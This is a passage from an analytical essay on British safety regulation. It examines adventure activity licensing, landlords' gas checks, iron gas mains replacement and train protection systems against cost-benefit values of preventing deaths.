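These figures cannot show whether licensing had any effect. There was one fatal accident before it and one after, with no record of how many children took part in either period. One fatal accident in fifteen years is statistically compatible with a long-run average anywhere from one every three years to one every few centuries. Kite's conviction also gave every other provider a strong reason to improve, even without licensing. Injuries would be a better measure because there are more of them, but HSE could not identify all the non-fatal injuries under the scheme, so there is no reliable later figure to compare with the 175 accidents that Paice cited.

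Both sides nevertheless used the single death as evidence. APIL argued in 2011 that it proved licensing had worked, while HSE took it as a sign that the sector was low-risk and did not need routine inspection. Either could be right, since a dangerous but well-controlled activity would have the same safety record as a fairly safe one.

The count also leaves out deaths in exempt groups. In 2018 Ben Leonard died on a Scout trip to North Wales, and the coroner later raised concern that no independent regulator proactively inspected the Scout Association's adventurous activities. HSE (2024) replied that the Scouts were exempt from licensing but still had duties under the 1974 Act, which HSE could enforce. It had not done so in this case. HSE had wrongly told first the coroner's office and later the local council that the council was responsible for investigating, and it began its own investigation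 only about six years after the death. The general law protects people less than it appears to if the authorities do not know who should enforce it.

### Children in the care of strangers

The best argument for licensing is that the people who bear the risk do not control it. A parent who signs a consent form for a canoeing trip cannot tell whether the instructor is competent or whether the centre owns any flares. The child can tell even less, and will probably do what the instructor says. At Lyme Bay, the person in charge had received a written warning, which the parents knew nothing about.

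HSE's research gives some support to the idea that these features matter to people. In one study in *Valuation of health and safety benefits*, Chilton and colleagues asked people, as citizens, to choose which deaths society should prevent first. The victims' age and who was to blame were among the most important factors in their choices. However, people gave priority to everyone under 40, so the result does not show a special concern for children.

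A licence can also save work, because without one each school or council has to check a provider itself, and the provider has to answer the same questions many times. HSE accepted this in 2011 but could not quantify the saving. It also reported that many providers valued the inspectors' advice, and that some did not know their duties under the general law and relied on the licensing authority to keep them safe.

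Lord Young of Graffham, a former Conservative minister, argued against licensing in *Common Sense, Common Safety* (2010), his review of health and safety for the government. HSE's 2011 paper quotes his view that the scheme added little to young people's safety and that its cost discouraged new businesses, especially small ones. A lone instructor pays the same fee as a large centre, so the complaint about small businesses has some force. But the number of licence holders rose from 916 in 2000 to 1,240 in 2011, so the barrier cannot have been very high. Young also said that the scheme covered too few activities. APIL agreed, but concluded that it should be extended, for instance to trampoline parks, where ambulances were called more than 700 times in 2017.

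Safety rules might also deprive children of adventures. Tes, in *Licensing scheme kept for adventure activities*, quotes a complaint about safety rules in general, that many young people miss out because their teachers "feel threatened by legislation". HSE thought that abolishing the licence could itself mean fewer trips, because schools would lose confidence in providers, but neither side had measured the effect.

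HSE estimated that replacing the licence with a code of practice would save £5.2 million over ten years across Great Britain, after allowing for new costs such as voluntary badges and outside advice. The estimate assumed that safety would stay the same, which HSE justified by "the absence of evidence either way". One extra accident like Lyme Bay in the decade would cancel the saving, because four deaths would cost about £5.5 million at the value of preventing a fatality (VPF) given by Chilton and colleagues, £1.38 million in 2004 prices. If licensing prevents such an accident only once every twenty years, justifying it on deaths alone would mean valuing each child's death at nearly twice the standard figure. Many people would probably accept that, and Spackman thought careful cost-benefit analysis could include the wellbeing of children. On these figures, the gap between societal concern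 and cost-benefit analysis is smaller than HSE's use of the case suggests.

### Two attempts at abolition

The government accepted Young's recommendation in October 2010. In 2011, HSE consulted on what should replace licensing in England, but not on whether to abolish it.

The plan failed because Scotland and Wales disagreed with it. Wales decided in March 2012 to keep licensing, and Scotland followed in June. The Scottish Government's consultation paper had described the 1995 Act as "a reaction to a specific tragedy", but also said that most Scottish providers now welcomed licensing. The industry was split, but grough (2012), an outdoor news site, reported that the Scottish sport minister, Shona Robison, said there was a strong view, particularly in education and local government, that parents needed the reassurance of a statutory scheme.

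HSE then paused abolition in England. The British Mountaineering Council (BMC) thought that Scotland's decision had made abolition there "almost untenable", since many providers work across borders. Solicitors Journal reported in *APIL welcomes change of heart on adventure regulator* that officials in London also said they had listened to industry concerns. The Scottish Government's *AALA position paper* (2013) recorded that by December 2013 the UK government no longer proposed to repeal the Act.

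HSE tried again in 2018 with a discussion document that offered three options: keep the scheme with higher fees, extend it to more activities with higher fees, or replace it with voluntary accreditation run by the industry. APIL and the Scottish Advisory Panel for Outdoor Education (SAPOE), whose members advise local authorities, wanted the scheme extended. SAPOE noted in *HSE Review of AALA* that neither of the two main voluntary schemes had more than 15 holders in Scotland, and it feared that unsafe providers would stay out of a new one.

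HSE's board chose the voluntary scheme that September. In Adventure UK's *Update on HSE Review Of Licensing and the development of Option 3* (2021), the industry group developing the scheme listed HSE's conditions. The scheme had to maintain current standards and give parents and teachers enough reassurance, while costing businesses and taxpayers less. Adventure UK hoped the Act would be repealed by 2023–25.

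That did not happen. In *Adventure activities licensing proposed changes* (2024), HSE consulted on how long licences should last and how to assess applications, and said it wanted to maintain the assurance the scheme provided. Since April 2025, providers with a good record have been able to gain an extra year at each renewal, according to HSE's *Changes to the Adventure Activities Licensing Authority from 1 April 2025*. HSE also signed a new inspection contract worth about £1.47 million, according to *The Provision of an Adventure Activity Licensing Authority* (2025). The contract lasts three years with two optional extensions, so licensing could continue under it until 2030.

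The scheme has become less burdensome. Since 2020 inspectors have examined the paperwork before visiting, and they can renew a licence without a visit if the application satisfies them, as HSE's *Adventure Activities Licensing Authority* (2020) set out. The fee was £715 in April 2026, according to *HSE fees and charges*. It had not changed since 2007, so a licence had become considerably cheaper in real terms.

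### A passing reaction or a settled preference?

HSE had admitted that regulators recognise a passing change in values only with hindsight, and thirty years of licensing now provide some hindsight. People were still defending licensing 25 years after the deaths, after HSE had published the scheme's costs, and two of the options in 2018 explicitly involved higher fees. If the demand for licensing had been only a reaction to the news, it should have faded along with the coverage, or once people saw what the scheme cost.

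However, most of the people who defended licensing had a stake in it. Licensed providers gain a marketing advantage, local authorities avoid doing their own checks, and injury lawyers have a professional interest in safety law. They may have been right about what parents want, but a consultation cannot establish that, because people choose whether to respond. A survey asking a representative sample of parents what they would pay for an inspected centre would be much better evidence.

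Inertia also helped the scheme to survive. Abolishing it needs an Act of Parliament and, in practice, agreement with Scotland and Wales, while keeping it requires no new law. HSE would not recommend repeal until the industry had built a replacement. The scheme's survival therefore may not mean that a government would create it today. Northern Ireland never had one and relies on voluntary accreditation. In their *Activities Licensing update*, SAPOE and the Scottish Adventure Activities Forum thought it "highly unlikely" that the Scottish Government would start or pay for a statutory scheme if the British one ended. HSE considered licensing voluntary organisations before the 2018 consultation but decided against it, according to a ministerial answer published by Parallel Parliament.

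A more recent commercial trip also ended in four deaths, when adult paddleboarders drowned after going over a weir in Wales. In April 2025 a court sentenced the organiser to ten and a half years in prison, according to the public prosecutor (CPS, 2025). In *Paddle board tragedy prompts broader safety questions*, the law firm Moore Barlow noted urgent calls for stricter regulation. Yet in May 2026 a provider that took only adults still needed no licence. The comparison suggests that the victims' age mattered a great deal in 1995, although one pair of accidents is weak evidence and the political climate had changed.

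The wish for independent checks on people who take children climbing or canoeing appears to be lasting. Support for this particular law is harder to judge, because no government has had to decide again whether to introduce it.

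## Gas safety in rented homes and under the street

Tenants depend on their landlord to keep the boiler safe, as parents depend on an activity centre to have flares and tow ropes. For gas, however, HSE had good national figures. Between 1994/95 and 1998/99, fires, explosions and carbon monoxide poisoning from gas killed an average of 1 in 1,510,000 people in Great Britain each year, which is below the level HSE treats as broadly acceptable.

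HSE reported in its 2001 framework that gas incidents still caused societal concern. It singled out "unscrupulous landlords" who avoided the cost of simple safety checks and so put their tenants, often young people, at greater risk. It wrote that such concerns in effect "override averaged numerical considerations". People may object to what these landlords do, however small the danger. Or the national average may simply understate the risk to their tenants, in which case a regulator needs better figures rather than a theory of public concern.

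### What landlords must do

A gas heater that burns badly or has a blocked flue can fill a room with carbon monoxide, which has no colour or smell. The Gas Safety (Installation and Use) Regulations 1998 require landlords to keep the gas appliances and flues they provide in a safe condition, have a registered engineer check them every year, and give tenants a copy of the record. Homeowners do not have to arrange yearly checks on appliances they use themselves.

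A landlord who skips the yearly gas safety check commits an offence even if no one is poisoned, so HSE can act before anyone is harmed. HSE said it had responded to public concern with "firm enforcement action where appropriate" and with publicity about the checks. Publicity can help because a tenant who knows that there is a record of the check can ask to see it. HSE did not say how many landlords it had prosecuted or how many ignored the duty to check, so it is hard to judge how much difference enforcement made.

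### Blame as a reason for concern

The philosopher Jonathan Wolff used the landlords as his central example in "Railway safety and the ethics of the tolerability of risk", a 2002 report for the railway industry. Michael Spackman reviewed the report in his part of the study by Chilton and colleagues. As Spackman describes it, Wolff thought the key point was that unscrupulous people were imposing the risk, not that the tenants were young. The public cares who is exposing others to danger and "with what moral justification", so reckless, negligent, incompetent or selfish behaviour can cause great concern even when it is unlikely to do much harm.

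Wolff compared an accidental death with a murder, which has the same direct consequence but a quite different moral character. He suggested that people judge risks to themselves mainly by the consequences, but as citizens also judge whether someone is doing wrong.

In a later paper, *Risk, Fear, Blame, Shame and the Regulation of Public Safety*, Wolff turned this into a general account of how people think about risk. Standard analysis considers how bad a hazard is and how likely it is. Wolff added its cause. A house may burn down because rodents gnawed through a wire, because an electrician did careless work or because someone set fire to it. The victims' deaths are equally gruesome in each case. A society that wanted only to save as many lives as possible would spend its money on whichever of safety checks, training and policing prevented the most deaths per pound. But a society might decide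 to tackle arson first, even if that saved fewer lives.

According to Wolff, fear usually depends on how large and likely the harm is, and blame on what caused it. People can also be outraged by a risk they do not face. This would explain why a homeowner with a well-serviced boiler might be angry about somebody else's landlord.

Wolff distinguished several kinds of blameworthy behaviour. A landlord who knows that a boiler may be dangerous and skips the check to save money is reckless. One who has never thought about the boiler is negligent, and one who tries to have a fault repaired but bungles the arrangements is incompetent. However, Wolff examined only malice in detail, and few landlords intend to harm their tenants. He suggested that people may give priority to malicious threats partly because nobody can estimate how likely harm is once an arsonist is at large. Tenants may be similarly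 unable to estimate their risk, because they often cannot tell what kind of landlord they have.

This theory describes what people object to. In the later paper, Wolff took no view on whether safety policy should follow those objections or save as many lives as the money allows.

### What a national average leaves out

Spackman was not persuaded that blame explained the landlord case. HSE had averaged the deaths over the whole population, and he thought that people in rented homes with gas appliances probably faced a considerably higher risk, which could easily be in the tolerable region.

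A hypothetical calculation shows how large the difference could be. Great Britain had about 57 million people at the time, so HSE's average implies roughly 38 deaths a year. The calculation assumes that 1 million people rented from landlords who neglected their gas appliances, and that 20 of the deaths were among them.

| Hypothetical group | People | Deaths a year | Yearly risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|
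| Tenants of careless landlords | 1 million | 20 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Everyone else | 56 million | 18 | 1 in 3.1 million |
| Whole population | 57 million | 38 | 1 in 1.5 million |

The national average has not changed, but these tenants face twenty times the broadly acceptable risk and about sixty times the risk of everyone else. Their risk is still well below HSE's upper limit for the public, 1 in 10,000. It would exceed that limit only if all 38 deaths occurred in a group of fewer than 380,000 people. So the practical question is whether a yearly check is worth its cost.

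Suppose that three of these tenants share a house, and that a check would remove all their risk from gas. At £1 million for each death prevented, the check is worth:

3 × 1/50,000 × £1,000,000 = £60 a year

At the national average risk, the same check would be worth about £2. If it cost £50, it would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test based on the tenants' own risk, but would cost about 25 times its value based on the average. The duty also applies to careful landlords, whose tenants gain less from it, but HSE cannot know which landlords are careful unless somebody checks.

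These numbers are invented, and HSE's account of the case has no separate figure for tenants. But they show how Spackman could conclude that HSE had done little more than require what was reasonably practicable, even though HSE wrote about overriding the numbers.

Spackman also found no ethical reason to hold landlords to a higher standard than employers. The law protects people from hazards that others control at work, on transport, and in food and medicine. He suggested that much of this regulation makes up for information that consumers cannot easily get. The gas rules fit this explanation quite well, since they apply to good and bad landlords alike but do not require homeowners to check their own boilers. Spackman thought HSE's reference to young people was a more plausible sign of ethical concern. He added that unscrupulous landlords make good newspaper stories, so the wish to avoid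 blame may also have played a part.

Spackman also objected that blame typically emerges after an accident, with a surge of media coverage, whereas regulators have to set standards beforehand. He accepted that police should investigate a murder, and rescuers should try to save someone in imminent danger, without first asking whether the effort is worth the money. But he doubted that this justified spending more in advance to reduce the risk of murder than the people at risk would think the reduction was worth.

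This objection is weaker against landlords than against a railway company after a crash. A landlord who knowingly skips a gas check has already done something wrong, and an inspector can prove it before anyone in the house is harmed. But the landlord's guilt matters mainly for how hard HSE should pursue the landlord, and has little bearing on how often engineers should check a boiler. Spackman himself observed that HSE might be monitoring and enforcing the gas rules more rigorously than the rules for some other hazards with similar individual risks.

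### Iron mains and exploding houses

When HSE launched the 2001 framework, it chose gas explosions in residential areas as one of three case studies, alongside outdoor activity centres and train protection. The danger came from old iron mains that Transco, which ran most of the gas network, had inherited. Many were laid before the Second World War, and some in Victorian times.

*Proposals for amendments to the Pipelines Safety Regulations 1996* (2002), a consultation paper from the Health and Safety Commission, which then oversaw HSE, describes how iron gas pipes fail. Cast iron fractures, for instance under heavy traffic or when the ground moves. Ductile iron is more flexible but corrodes, and plugs of corroded metal can suddenly blow out. The escaping gas may collect in a cellar or a room and ignite.

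About 91,000 km of iron mains lay within 30 metres of buildings, and they failed some 23,000 times a year. Gas collected inside a building in about 600 of these cases, and three or four led to a serious fire or explosion. One or two people died in an average year. The Commission counted 60 major incidents and 27 deaths over fifteen years. Three explosions accounted for 17 of the deaths: Putney in London (eight) and Rutherglen near Glasgow (five), both in 1985, and Larkhall in Lanarkshire (four) in 1999.

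A misleading average cannot explain much of the concern about mains. Twenty-seven deaths in fifteen years is 1.8 a year. That would mean a yearly risk of 1 in a million for the average person living near these pipes if there were only 1.8 million such people, or about 20 for every kilometre of pipe. Ordinary residential streets have far more, so their average risk was lower. Some pipes were more dangerous than others, and HSE dealt with one group early. After the Larkhall investigation, Transco agreed with HSE in September 2000 to replace all 2,300 km of medium-pressure ductile iron mains near buildings by the end of 2002.

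The risk figures for the rest of the network supported doing less. Transco and its predecessors had been replacing iron mains since 1977, and major incidents had fallen from about 25 a year in the 1970s to 3.5. Transco then used a risk-based method it had agreed with HSE and Ofgem, the energy regulator, which could have required it to replace only a few hundred kilometres of cast iron a year, and eventually very little.

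HSE decided in 2001 that this was no longer acceptable. Its enforcement policy first cited "a high level of societal concern" about the possible consequences of a failed main, but also relied heavily on uncertainty. The fracture rate had risen from about 13 per 100 km in 1977 to 14.5 in 1999, and Transco could not determine the pipes' condition without digging up the whole "at risk" network. HSE thought parts of the network could conceivably reach the end of their reliable life within 20 to 30 years.

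If that happened, Transco might have to cut off the gas, probably in winter, and dig up busy roads without time to plan the work safely. Reconnecting homes would also be dangerous. Reconnecting 3,000 customers safely would take at least two weeks, and some might try to relight their appliances themselves. HSE also feared that widespread failures and a catastrophic explosion could damage public confidence so badly that people would no longer accept the risk.

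### What the faster programme cost

HSE considered three timetables. At the average rate since 1977, Transco would finish in 35 years, at a net cost of £5.8 billion in present values. HSE regarded this pace as the legal minimum. A 30-year programme would cost £6.5 billion and a 25-year one £7.3 billion. HSE chose 30 years because the fastest option would have needed more trained workers than Transco could be sure of finding and might have caused intolerable disruption. The programme began in 2002. Ofgem agreed to take the cost into account when setting limits on Transco's charges, so Transco could pass much of it on to gas customers.

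At existing failure rates, finishing in 30 years instead of 35 would prevent about four major incidents for an extra £650 million, or around £160 million each. The Commission did not calculate a cost per death, but its figures imply one. The 60 past incidents killed 27 people, or 0.45 per incident, so preventing four would save about 1.8 lives:

£650 million ÷ 1.8 = about £360 million per death prevented

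That is 360 times the VPF at the time, although it leaves out injuries and damage to homes.

HSE justified the extra cost as "essentially an insurance premium" against the network wearing out quickly. The Commission estimated that an emergency programme to replace about 11% of the low- and medium-pressure network would cost £12.1 billion, including the cost of disruption to gas users. The present value of that total was £3.8 billion if the emergency came after 20 years, or £2.8 billion if it came after 25.

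If faster replacement would prevent the emergency altogether, £650 million is a fair premium as long as the emergency would otherwise have at least a 17% chance of happening after 20 years, or 23% after 25. The chance would have to be at least 50% if faster replacement would only make the emergency smaller, which the Commission estimated would save £1.3 billion. These probabilities are high for an emergency that HSE called "conceivable". But the gross disproportion test would lower them. If HSE was prepared to make Transco spend three times the expected benefit, a chance of about 6% would be enough in the most favourable case. HSE said it could not quantify the risk accurately and gave no probability, so nobody could check whether the premium was reasonable.

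The new policy also reduced Transco's risk of prosecution. Under the Pipelines Safety Regulations 1996, operators had an absolute duty to keep their pipelines in good repair, which no company could fulfil with thousands of kilometres of ageing iron pipe. The Commission proposed that HSE approve a replacement programme, which the operator would have a legal duty to follow. In return, the operator would have a defence against prosecution if a pipe failed while awaiting replacement, unless it knew, or should have known, that the pipe needed immediate attention. Victims could still sue for damages. The proposal became regulation 13A.

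HSE responded to concern about the mains by having the pipes removed faster, while protecting a company that followed the plan from some criminal liability. This fits poorly with Wolff's 2002 claim that culpability "is the basis of societal concern". The public may have felt differently than HSE did, particularly after Larkhall.

### Ten and twenty years later

HSE and Ofgem asked the consultancy CEPA to review the programme after ten years. CEPA's *HSE/Ofgem* (2011) described the evidence that the programme had been effective as "mixed". The gas companies' data were often incomplete or inconsistent, partly because the programme had never specified what they should record. CEPA also found it hard to separate the effect of replacing pipes from that of the weather, and experts disagreed about how fast the remaining iron was deteriorating. It suggested examining decommissioned pipes systematically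 to see what state they had been in. HSE had justified the faster timetable by citing uncertainty about the pipes, and a decade of work had done little to reduce that uncertainty.

After the review, HSE revised its enforcement policy and renamed the scheme the Iron Mains Risk Reduction Programme. The policy now relies more on calculated risk for some of the bigger pipes. Under HSE's *Enforcement policy for the iron mains risk reduction programme 2026 to 2031*, operators assign risk scores to pipes in a category called Tier 2 and set a threshold for action. They may replace a pipe that scores below the threshold, for example if a cost-benefit analysis agreed with Ofgem supports it. The scoring method must account for both individual and cumulative risk.

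That requirement followed HSE's *Review of progress of the Iron Mains Risk Reduction Programme*, which covers 2013 to 2023 and raised concerns about how operators prioritised larger pipes. The review also found that failures per kilometre of remaining iron were increasing slightly. This is much slower than the deterioration HSE feared in 2001, but the programme may have kept it slow by removing pipes that were about to fail.

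The programme is due to finish in 2032, and its supporters no longer justify it on safety grounds alone. *Investing in mains replacement is key* (2025), from the gas engineers' professional body, IGEM, presents it as serving environmental goals as well. The programme's survival is therefore weak evidence that the public still wants to pay so much to prevent explosions.

### Hidden risk or moral objection?

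If tenants faced no more danger from gas than anyone else, the case for compulsory yearly checks would lose most of its force, because a check would be worth only a pound or two to each household. But many people would still want HSE to prosecute a landlord who knowingly left a tenant with a dangerous heater. The duty to check therefore seems to rest mainly on a risk to a minority, which HSE had not measured separately, and on tenants' inability to control that risk. Moral objection to the landlord's conduct better explains the public anger and the firm enforcement. A separate death rate for tenants would show whether the checks are worth their cost, but it would not weaken that objection.

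Neither explanation accounts for much with the iron mains, because the danger was spread among millions of people and HSE's case for faster replacement did not depend on anyone having behaved badly. The unmeasured risk came from the condition of the pipes, which could have affected a large part of the network. HSE also worried that one explosion could kill several people and that the public might then stop trusting the gas supply.

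## Train protection and whether dread justifies spending more

HSE's third case study for the launch of the 2001 framework was equipment that stops a train when its driver misses a red signal. Economists had already calculated the equipment's cost per death prevented, and HSE later paid for research into how much people dread dying in a train crash. Whether people who fear a hazard also want more money spent on reducing it can therefore be tested more directly for railways than for boilers or gas mains.

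### Two trains that passed red signals

In 1997 a high-speed train passed a red signal at Southall, in west London, and crashed, killing seven people. On 5 October 1999 a commuter train passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove, on the same line, and hit a high-speed train almost head-on. Both drivers and 29 passengers died, according to Railway Gazette.

When a driver passes a red signal by mistake, railway staff call it a "signal passed at danger", or SPAD. Dyer, in *The future for UK train protection systems*, reports 596 SPADs in 1999/2000, although they caused less than one fatal accident every two years. The drivers' main aid was the Automatic Warning System, which sounded an alarm in the cab before a red signal and applied the brakes unless the driver cancelled the alarm. The system did not stop a driver who cancelled the alarm and kept going.

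At Southall even this system was off, because nobody had repaired a reported fault. At Ladbroke Grove, drivers had already passed the same signal at red eight times in about five years, according to the law firm Thompsons. BBC News' *Crash report blames 'lamentable' failures* (2001) reported that Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, blamed Railtrack, which ran the tracks and signals, for a "lamentable failure" to respond to safety warnings. Cullen also criticised the training of the commuter train's driver, who had joined the industry only in the February before the crash.

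A better system, Automatic Train Protection (ATP), already existed. It supervises a train's speed continuously and brakes if the train is going too fast for the signals or track ahead. The inquiry into a crash at Clapham Junction, which killed 35 people, had recommended ATP in 1989, and British Rail, the state operator, tried it on two lines. The high-speed train at Southall carried ATP equipment that would have prevented the crash, but it was not in use.

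The transport secretary, Brian Mawhinney, decided not to install ATP across the whole network because the costs far outweighed the benefits (Hansard, 1995). The accidents it could prevent caused about 3% of deaths and injuries on the railways, excluding trespassers and suicides. Mawhinney's safety advisers thought other investments would save more lives for the money, but that ATP or something similar might be justified on parts of the network. Mawhinney accepted this.

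The industry then developed a simpler device, the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS), which uses pairs of transmitter loops on the track. The first pair is some way before the signal. One loop starts a timer on the train, and if the train reaches the other loop before the timer finishes and the signal is red, the brakes come on. A second pair, at the signal, stops any train that passes it at red, whatever its speed.

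TPWS acts late, so a fast train may still reach the point of collision. Dyer reports that the basic version could stop a train at 74 mph within the standard 200 yards beyond a signal, if its brakes were good enough. But trains could exceed 75 mph on about a third of the network. TPWS would have prevented the crash at Ladbroke Grove but not the one at Southall.

The government decided in 1998 to make TPWS compulsory and signed the regulations in the summer of 1999, so the decision was not a response to the Ladbroke Grove crash that October. The crash had more effect on the timetable, because Railtrack then promised to finish installing the system in 2003, a year early.

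### What the inquiries recommended

Cullen and Professor John Uff, who had led the Southall inquiry, held a joint inquiry into train protection and reported in March 2001. They supported TPWS as a stopgap but opposed any significant extension of British Rail's ATP, which they regarded as old technology. They preferred its European successor, ETCS, which provides similar protection and in its later versions sends instructions to the cab by radio. Railway Gazette's *Law may impose ETCS in Britain* reports that they wanted regulations requiring full protection by 2008 on all routes where trains exceed 160 km/h (100 mph).

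One estimate was that the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) would make deaths from trains passing signals at danger about two-thirds less likely. The industry was more optimistic, estimating that TPWS would remove over 80% of the risk that Automatic Train Protection could prevent (Hansard, 2002).

Cullen and Uff accepted that any future ATP would cost many times more than cost-benefit analysis could justify. They recommended it anyway, arguing that such analysis was only one factor in safety decisions and that there appeared to be a general consensus for the spending. They left the government to decide whether the money would do more good on other rail or road schemes. The apparent consensus is weak evidence of what the public wanted, because an inquiry into train crashes presumably hears mostly from people concerned with trains. Cullen did not dismiss the cost-benefit argument,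 however. In his report on Ladbroke Grove, he found that the commuter train's operator had made a "reasonable" decision in 1998 not to fit ATP.

### The price of preventing a death

Soon after Ladbroke Grove, BBC News (1999) put the cost of ATP at £14 million for each life saved. According to StrategicRISK, a trade magazine, British Rail expected to spend £750 million to save about 50 lives, at a time when the value of preventing a fatality (VPF) on the roads was about £700,000.

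The economist Andrew Evans (2013), in *The economics of railway safety*, gives figures that allow the same calculation for both systems. Over 20 years, with future sums discounted at 8% a year, ATP would have cost £482 million and saved £32 million in damage and disruption, a net cost of £450 million. The deaths and injuries it prevented were worth £25 million at a VPF of £784,000. To break even, the VPF would have had to be 18 times higher:

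£450 million ÷ £25 million × £784,000 = about £14 million

The same calculation for TPWS gives a net cost of £510 million, casualty benefits of £59 million at a VPF of £1.25 million, and a break-even VPF of £10.8 million. The calculation counts each injury as a fraction of a death.

| Proposal | Cost per death prevented | VPF at the time | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATP on the whole network | £14 million | £0.78 million | Rejected in 1995 |
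| TPWS on the whole network | £10.8 million | £1.25 million | Compulsory from 1999 |
| European system on a faster timetable, with TPWS already in place | £75 million | £1.25 million | Rejected after an industry report in 2002 |

TPWS was meant to be a quick and cheap replacement for ATP, but Dyer reports that by 1998 it had become much more complex and expensive than first proposed. The comparison in the table is rough. Evans discounted future sums for ATP but not for TPWS, which makes TPWS look better than it should, but also thinks British Rail's estimate of the cost of ATP was too low. Even so, the TPWS that the government required was probably not much better value than the ATP it had rejected four years earlier.

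BBC (2003) reported the view of the risk consultants Chris Elliott and Tony Taig that spending on roads could save a life for a hundredth of what it cost to save one with TPWS. On Evans's figures, that is about £110,000 per life saved on the roads. TPWS would prevent the equivalent of about 47 deaths over 20 years, so the same money might have prevented more than 4,000 on the roads if there were enough schemes that cheap. There probably were not, but even a small number of them would have saved more lives than TPWS.

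A higher VPF could not have closed the gap with the roads, but it might have made train protection worth its cost. The official VPF is uncertain. *The development of road and rail transport safety valuation* (Jones-Lee and Spackman, 2013) describes a 1982 survey in which over a third of those willing to pay anything offered the same amount for a small reduction in risk as for a larger one. In a later study, the median answer implied a VPF of about £0.5 million, but a few enormous answers pulled the raw average up to nearly £3 million. Officials chose £1 million. Even £3 million would have been less than a third of what TPWS cost per death prevented.

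Riddington, Beck and Cowie (2004), in *Evaluating train protection systems*, objected that British Rail had left catastrophes out of its calculation because it had no agreed way to include them. The deadliest ATP-preventable accident in British Rail's report had killed seven people, at Paisley in 1979, though British Rail accepted that one could easily kill about ten times as many. Riddington and colleagues simulated 25 years of accidents 1,000 times for the line between Paddington and Didcot, allowing for rare disasters, and argued for a higher value of about £3.2 million per rail death. ATP was worth its cost in more than half of the runs. Their criticism of the original analysis is fair, but both crashes had happened on that busy stretch of line, so the result is weak evidence about the rest of the network. It fits Mawhinney's view that ATP might be worthwhile in some places.

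Other countries have also spent far more on train protection than their own estimates of the benefits justified. In 2008 the United States Congress required a similar system after a collision in California killed 25 people, although the safety benefits were only 5% of the cost. Evans suggests that decision-makers fear being blamed for deaths that a known device could have prevented. The fear is stronger when the victims are passengers who did nothing wrong. If so, the extra spending does not necessarily reflect what passengers want.

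### Measuring dread

In "Public Perceptions of Risk and Preference-Based Values of Safety" (2002), Susan Chilton, Judith Covey and others asked people how much they valued preventing deaths on the railways compared with deaths on the roads. Before the Ladbroke Grove crash, people valued preventing a rail death 83% as much as preventing a road death, and afterwards they valued the two equally. The disaster dominated the news, but it raised the relative value of rail safety by only about a fifth, far too little to justify TPWS.

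People might still dread train crashes more than these values suggested, so HSE commissioned research that Chilton and colleagues published in 2007. For the first part, a Newcastle University team met 78 people in small groups in Newcastle, Norwich, Edinburgh and London in late 2003. The team told them the average yearly risk of death from several kinds of accident, and each person judged whether their own risk was higher or lower.

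Participants then had to accept a small increase in one of two risks, such as an extra 10 in 50 million chance of dying in "accident C" or the same increase for "accident E". After choosing one, they said how large that increase would have to become before they preferred the other. The researchers first hid the causes of death, so that only the existing level of each risk could affect the answers, and then repeated the choices with the causes named. If someone became less willing to accept a risk after learning that it was a train accident, the change was a measure of dread.

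The method least sensitive to extreme answers put the dread of train accidents at 3.5 times that of being killed as a pedestrian. The figure was 2.8 for fires in public places and between 1.1 and 1.6 for car accidents. Other methods gave figures for trains from 0.5 to nearly 19, because a few people had changed their answers drastically. The team concluded that people clearly dread train accidents, but it could not measure that dread well. When participants ranked the accidents by how much they dreaded them, trains came only slightly above cars.

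People can dread train crashes more without valuing their prevention more, the team argued, because they also care about how common a risk already is. The team had told participants that 40 people in 50 million die in train accidents each year, compared with 1,400 in cars. It fitted a formula to the earlier valuations and attributed almost all of the value of preventing a rail death to dread, and more than half of the value of preventing a car death to the high existing risk. The totals were about the same. Rail came to £1.41 million, as did cars in one of two sets of answers. The team therefore recommended a single VPF for all the causes it had studied.

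The formula is weak evidence for this explanation. The team fitted it to five data points and admitted that the close fit was largely due to the tiny sample. The formula also predicted a value of £0.73 million for deaths in house fires, whereas the earlier survey implied about £1.1 million.

The participants' reasoning had another problem. Suppose risk A is 400 in 50 million and risk B is 10 in 50 million. Adding 10 in 50 million to either has practically the same effect on a person's chance of dying. Yet 53 participants tried to make the two risks more equal, and only five treated equal increases as equally bad. "What I did was even them up", one explained. Someone who followed this rule strictly would accept a rise of 400 in B rather than a rise of 10 in A, which is forty times as much extra danger. The team suggested that people may have ignored the 50 million and treated the risks as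 much larger than they were.

This matters because the rule is a large part of what cancels out the dread. Under Spackman's standard of informed and considered preferences, a regulator might take account of people's dread, which seems to be a real feeling about how they might die, but correct their mistake about probabilities. Rail safety would then deserve a premium, though nobody could say how large. The team also favoured one value because it is simple to administer and treats people equally, and neither reason depends on this reasoning about dread.

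### What passengers want and what citizens want

Wolff distinguished between what people, as users, would pay for their own safety and what they, as citizens, think society ought to do. A commuter might refuse to pay higher fares for TPWS but still think the government should require it.

The Newcastle team had asked people about their own safety. In the second part of the research, a team from East Anglia, Durham and Queen Mary, London, asked 313 people to answer as citizens. Each person compared pairs of disasters and said which was worse. The disasters differed in how many people died, how old the victims were, how long they suffered and who was to blame.

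Participants gave rail passengers clear priority over car drivers. But the questions described the drivers as responsible for their own deaths and the rail passengers as blameless. The team used answers to questions that did not name the cause of death to estimate how participants would have chosen if the drivers had also been blameless. On that estimate, preventing a rail death was worth only 1.16 times as much as preventing a road death.

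Part of the preference for rail seems to remain even without blame. The team added a question that compared rail passengers with car passengers killed through someone else's fault:

| Deaths compared | Share who thought the rail deaths were worse |
|---|---|
| 10 car passengers, 10 rail passengers | 78% |
| 15 car passengers, 10 rail passengers | 58% |
| 25 car passengers, 10 rail passengers | 41% |

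Most people still thought 10 rail deaths were worse than 15 car deaths, which suggests a premium well above 16%. The groups had only 38 to 51 people each, and participants had no option to say the two were equally bad. Some thought railways in particular ought to be safe, or that rail victims died more violently.

Naming a cause could also make people almost ignore the number of deaths. When the team described two kinds of cancer without naming them, 53 of 102 people thought 50 deaths were worse than 25. After learning that smoking had caused the 50 deaths and asbestos the 25, only 26 still thought so. A regulator that followed these answers literally would protect blameless people but allow many more deaths among others. Many road victims, including pedestrians and children, are also blameless, and they would lose from any large shift of money from roads to rail.

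On the other hand, taxpayers probably paid for most of TPWS through railway subsidies. It is reasonable to consult people as citizens about how to spend public money, not only as passengers about what they would pay for their own safety. But citizens need to know what else the money could buy, and neither study included a question about whether they would save one life on the railways rather than a hundred on the roads.

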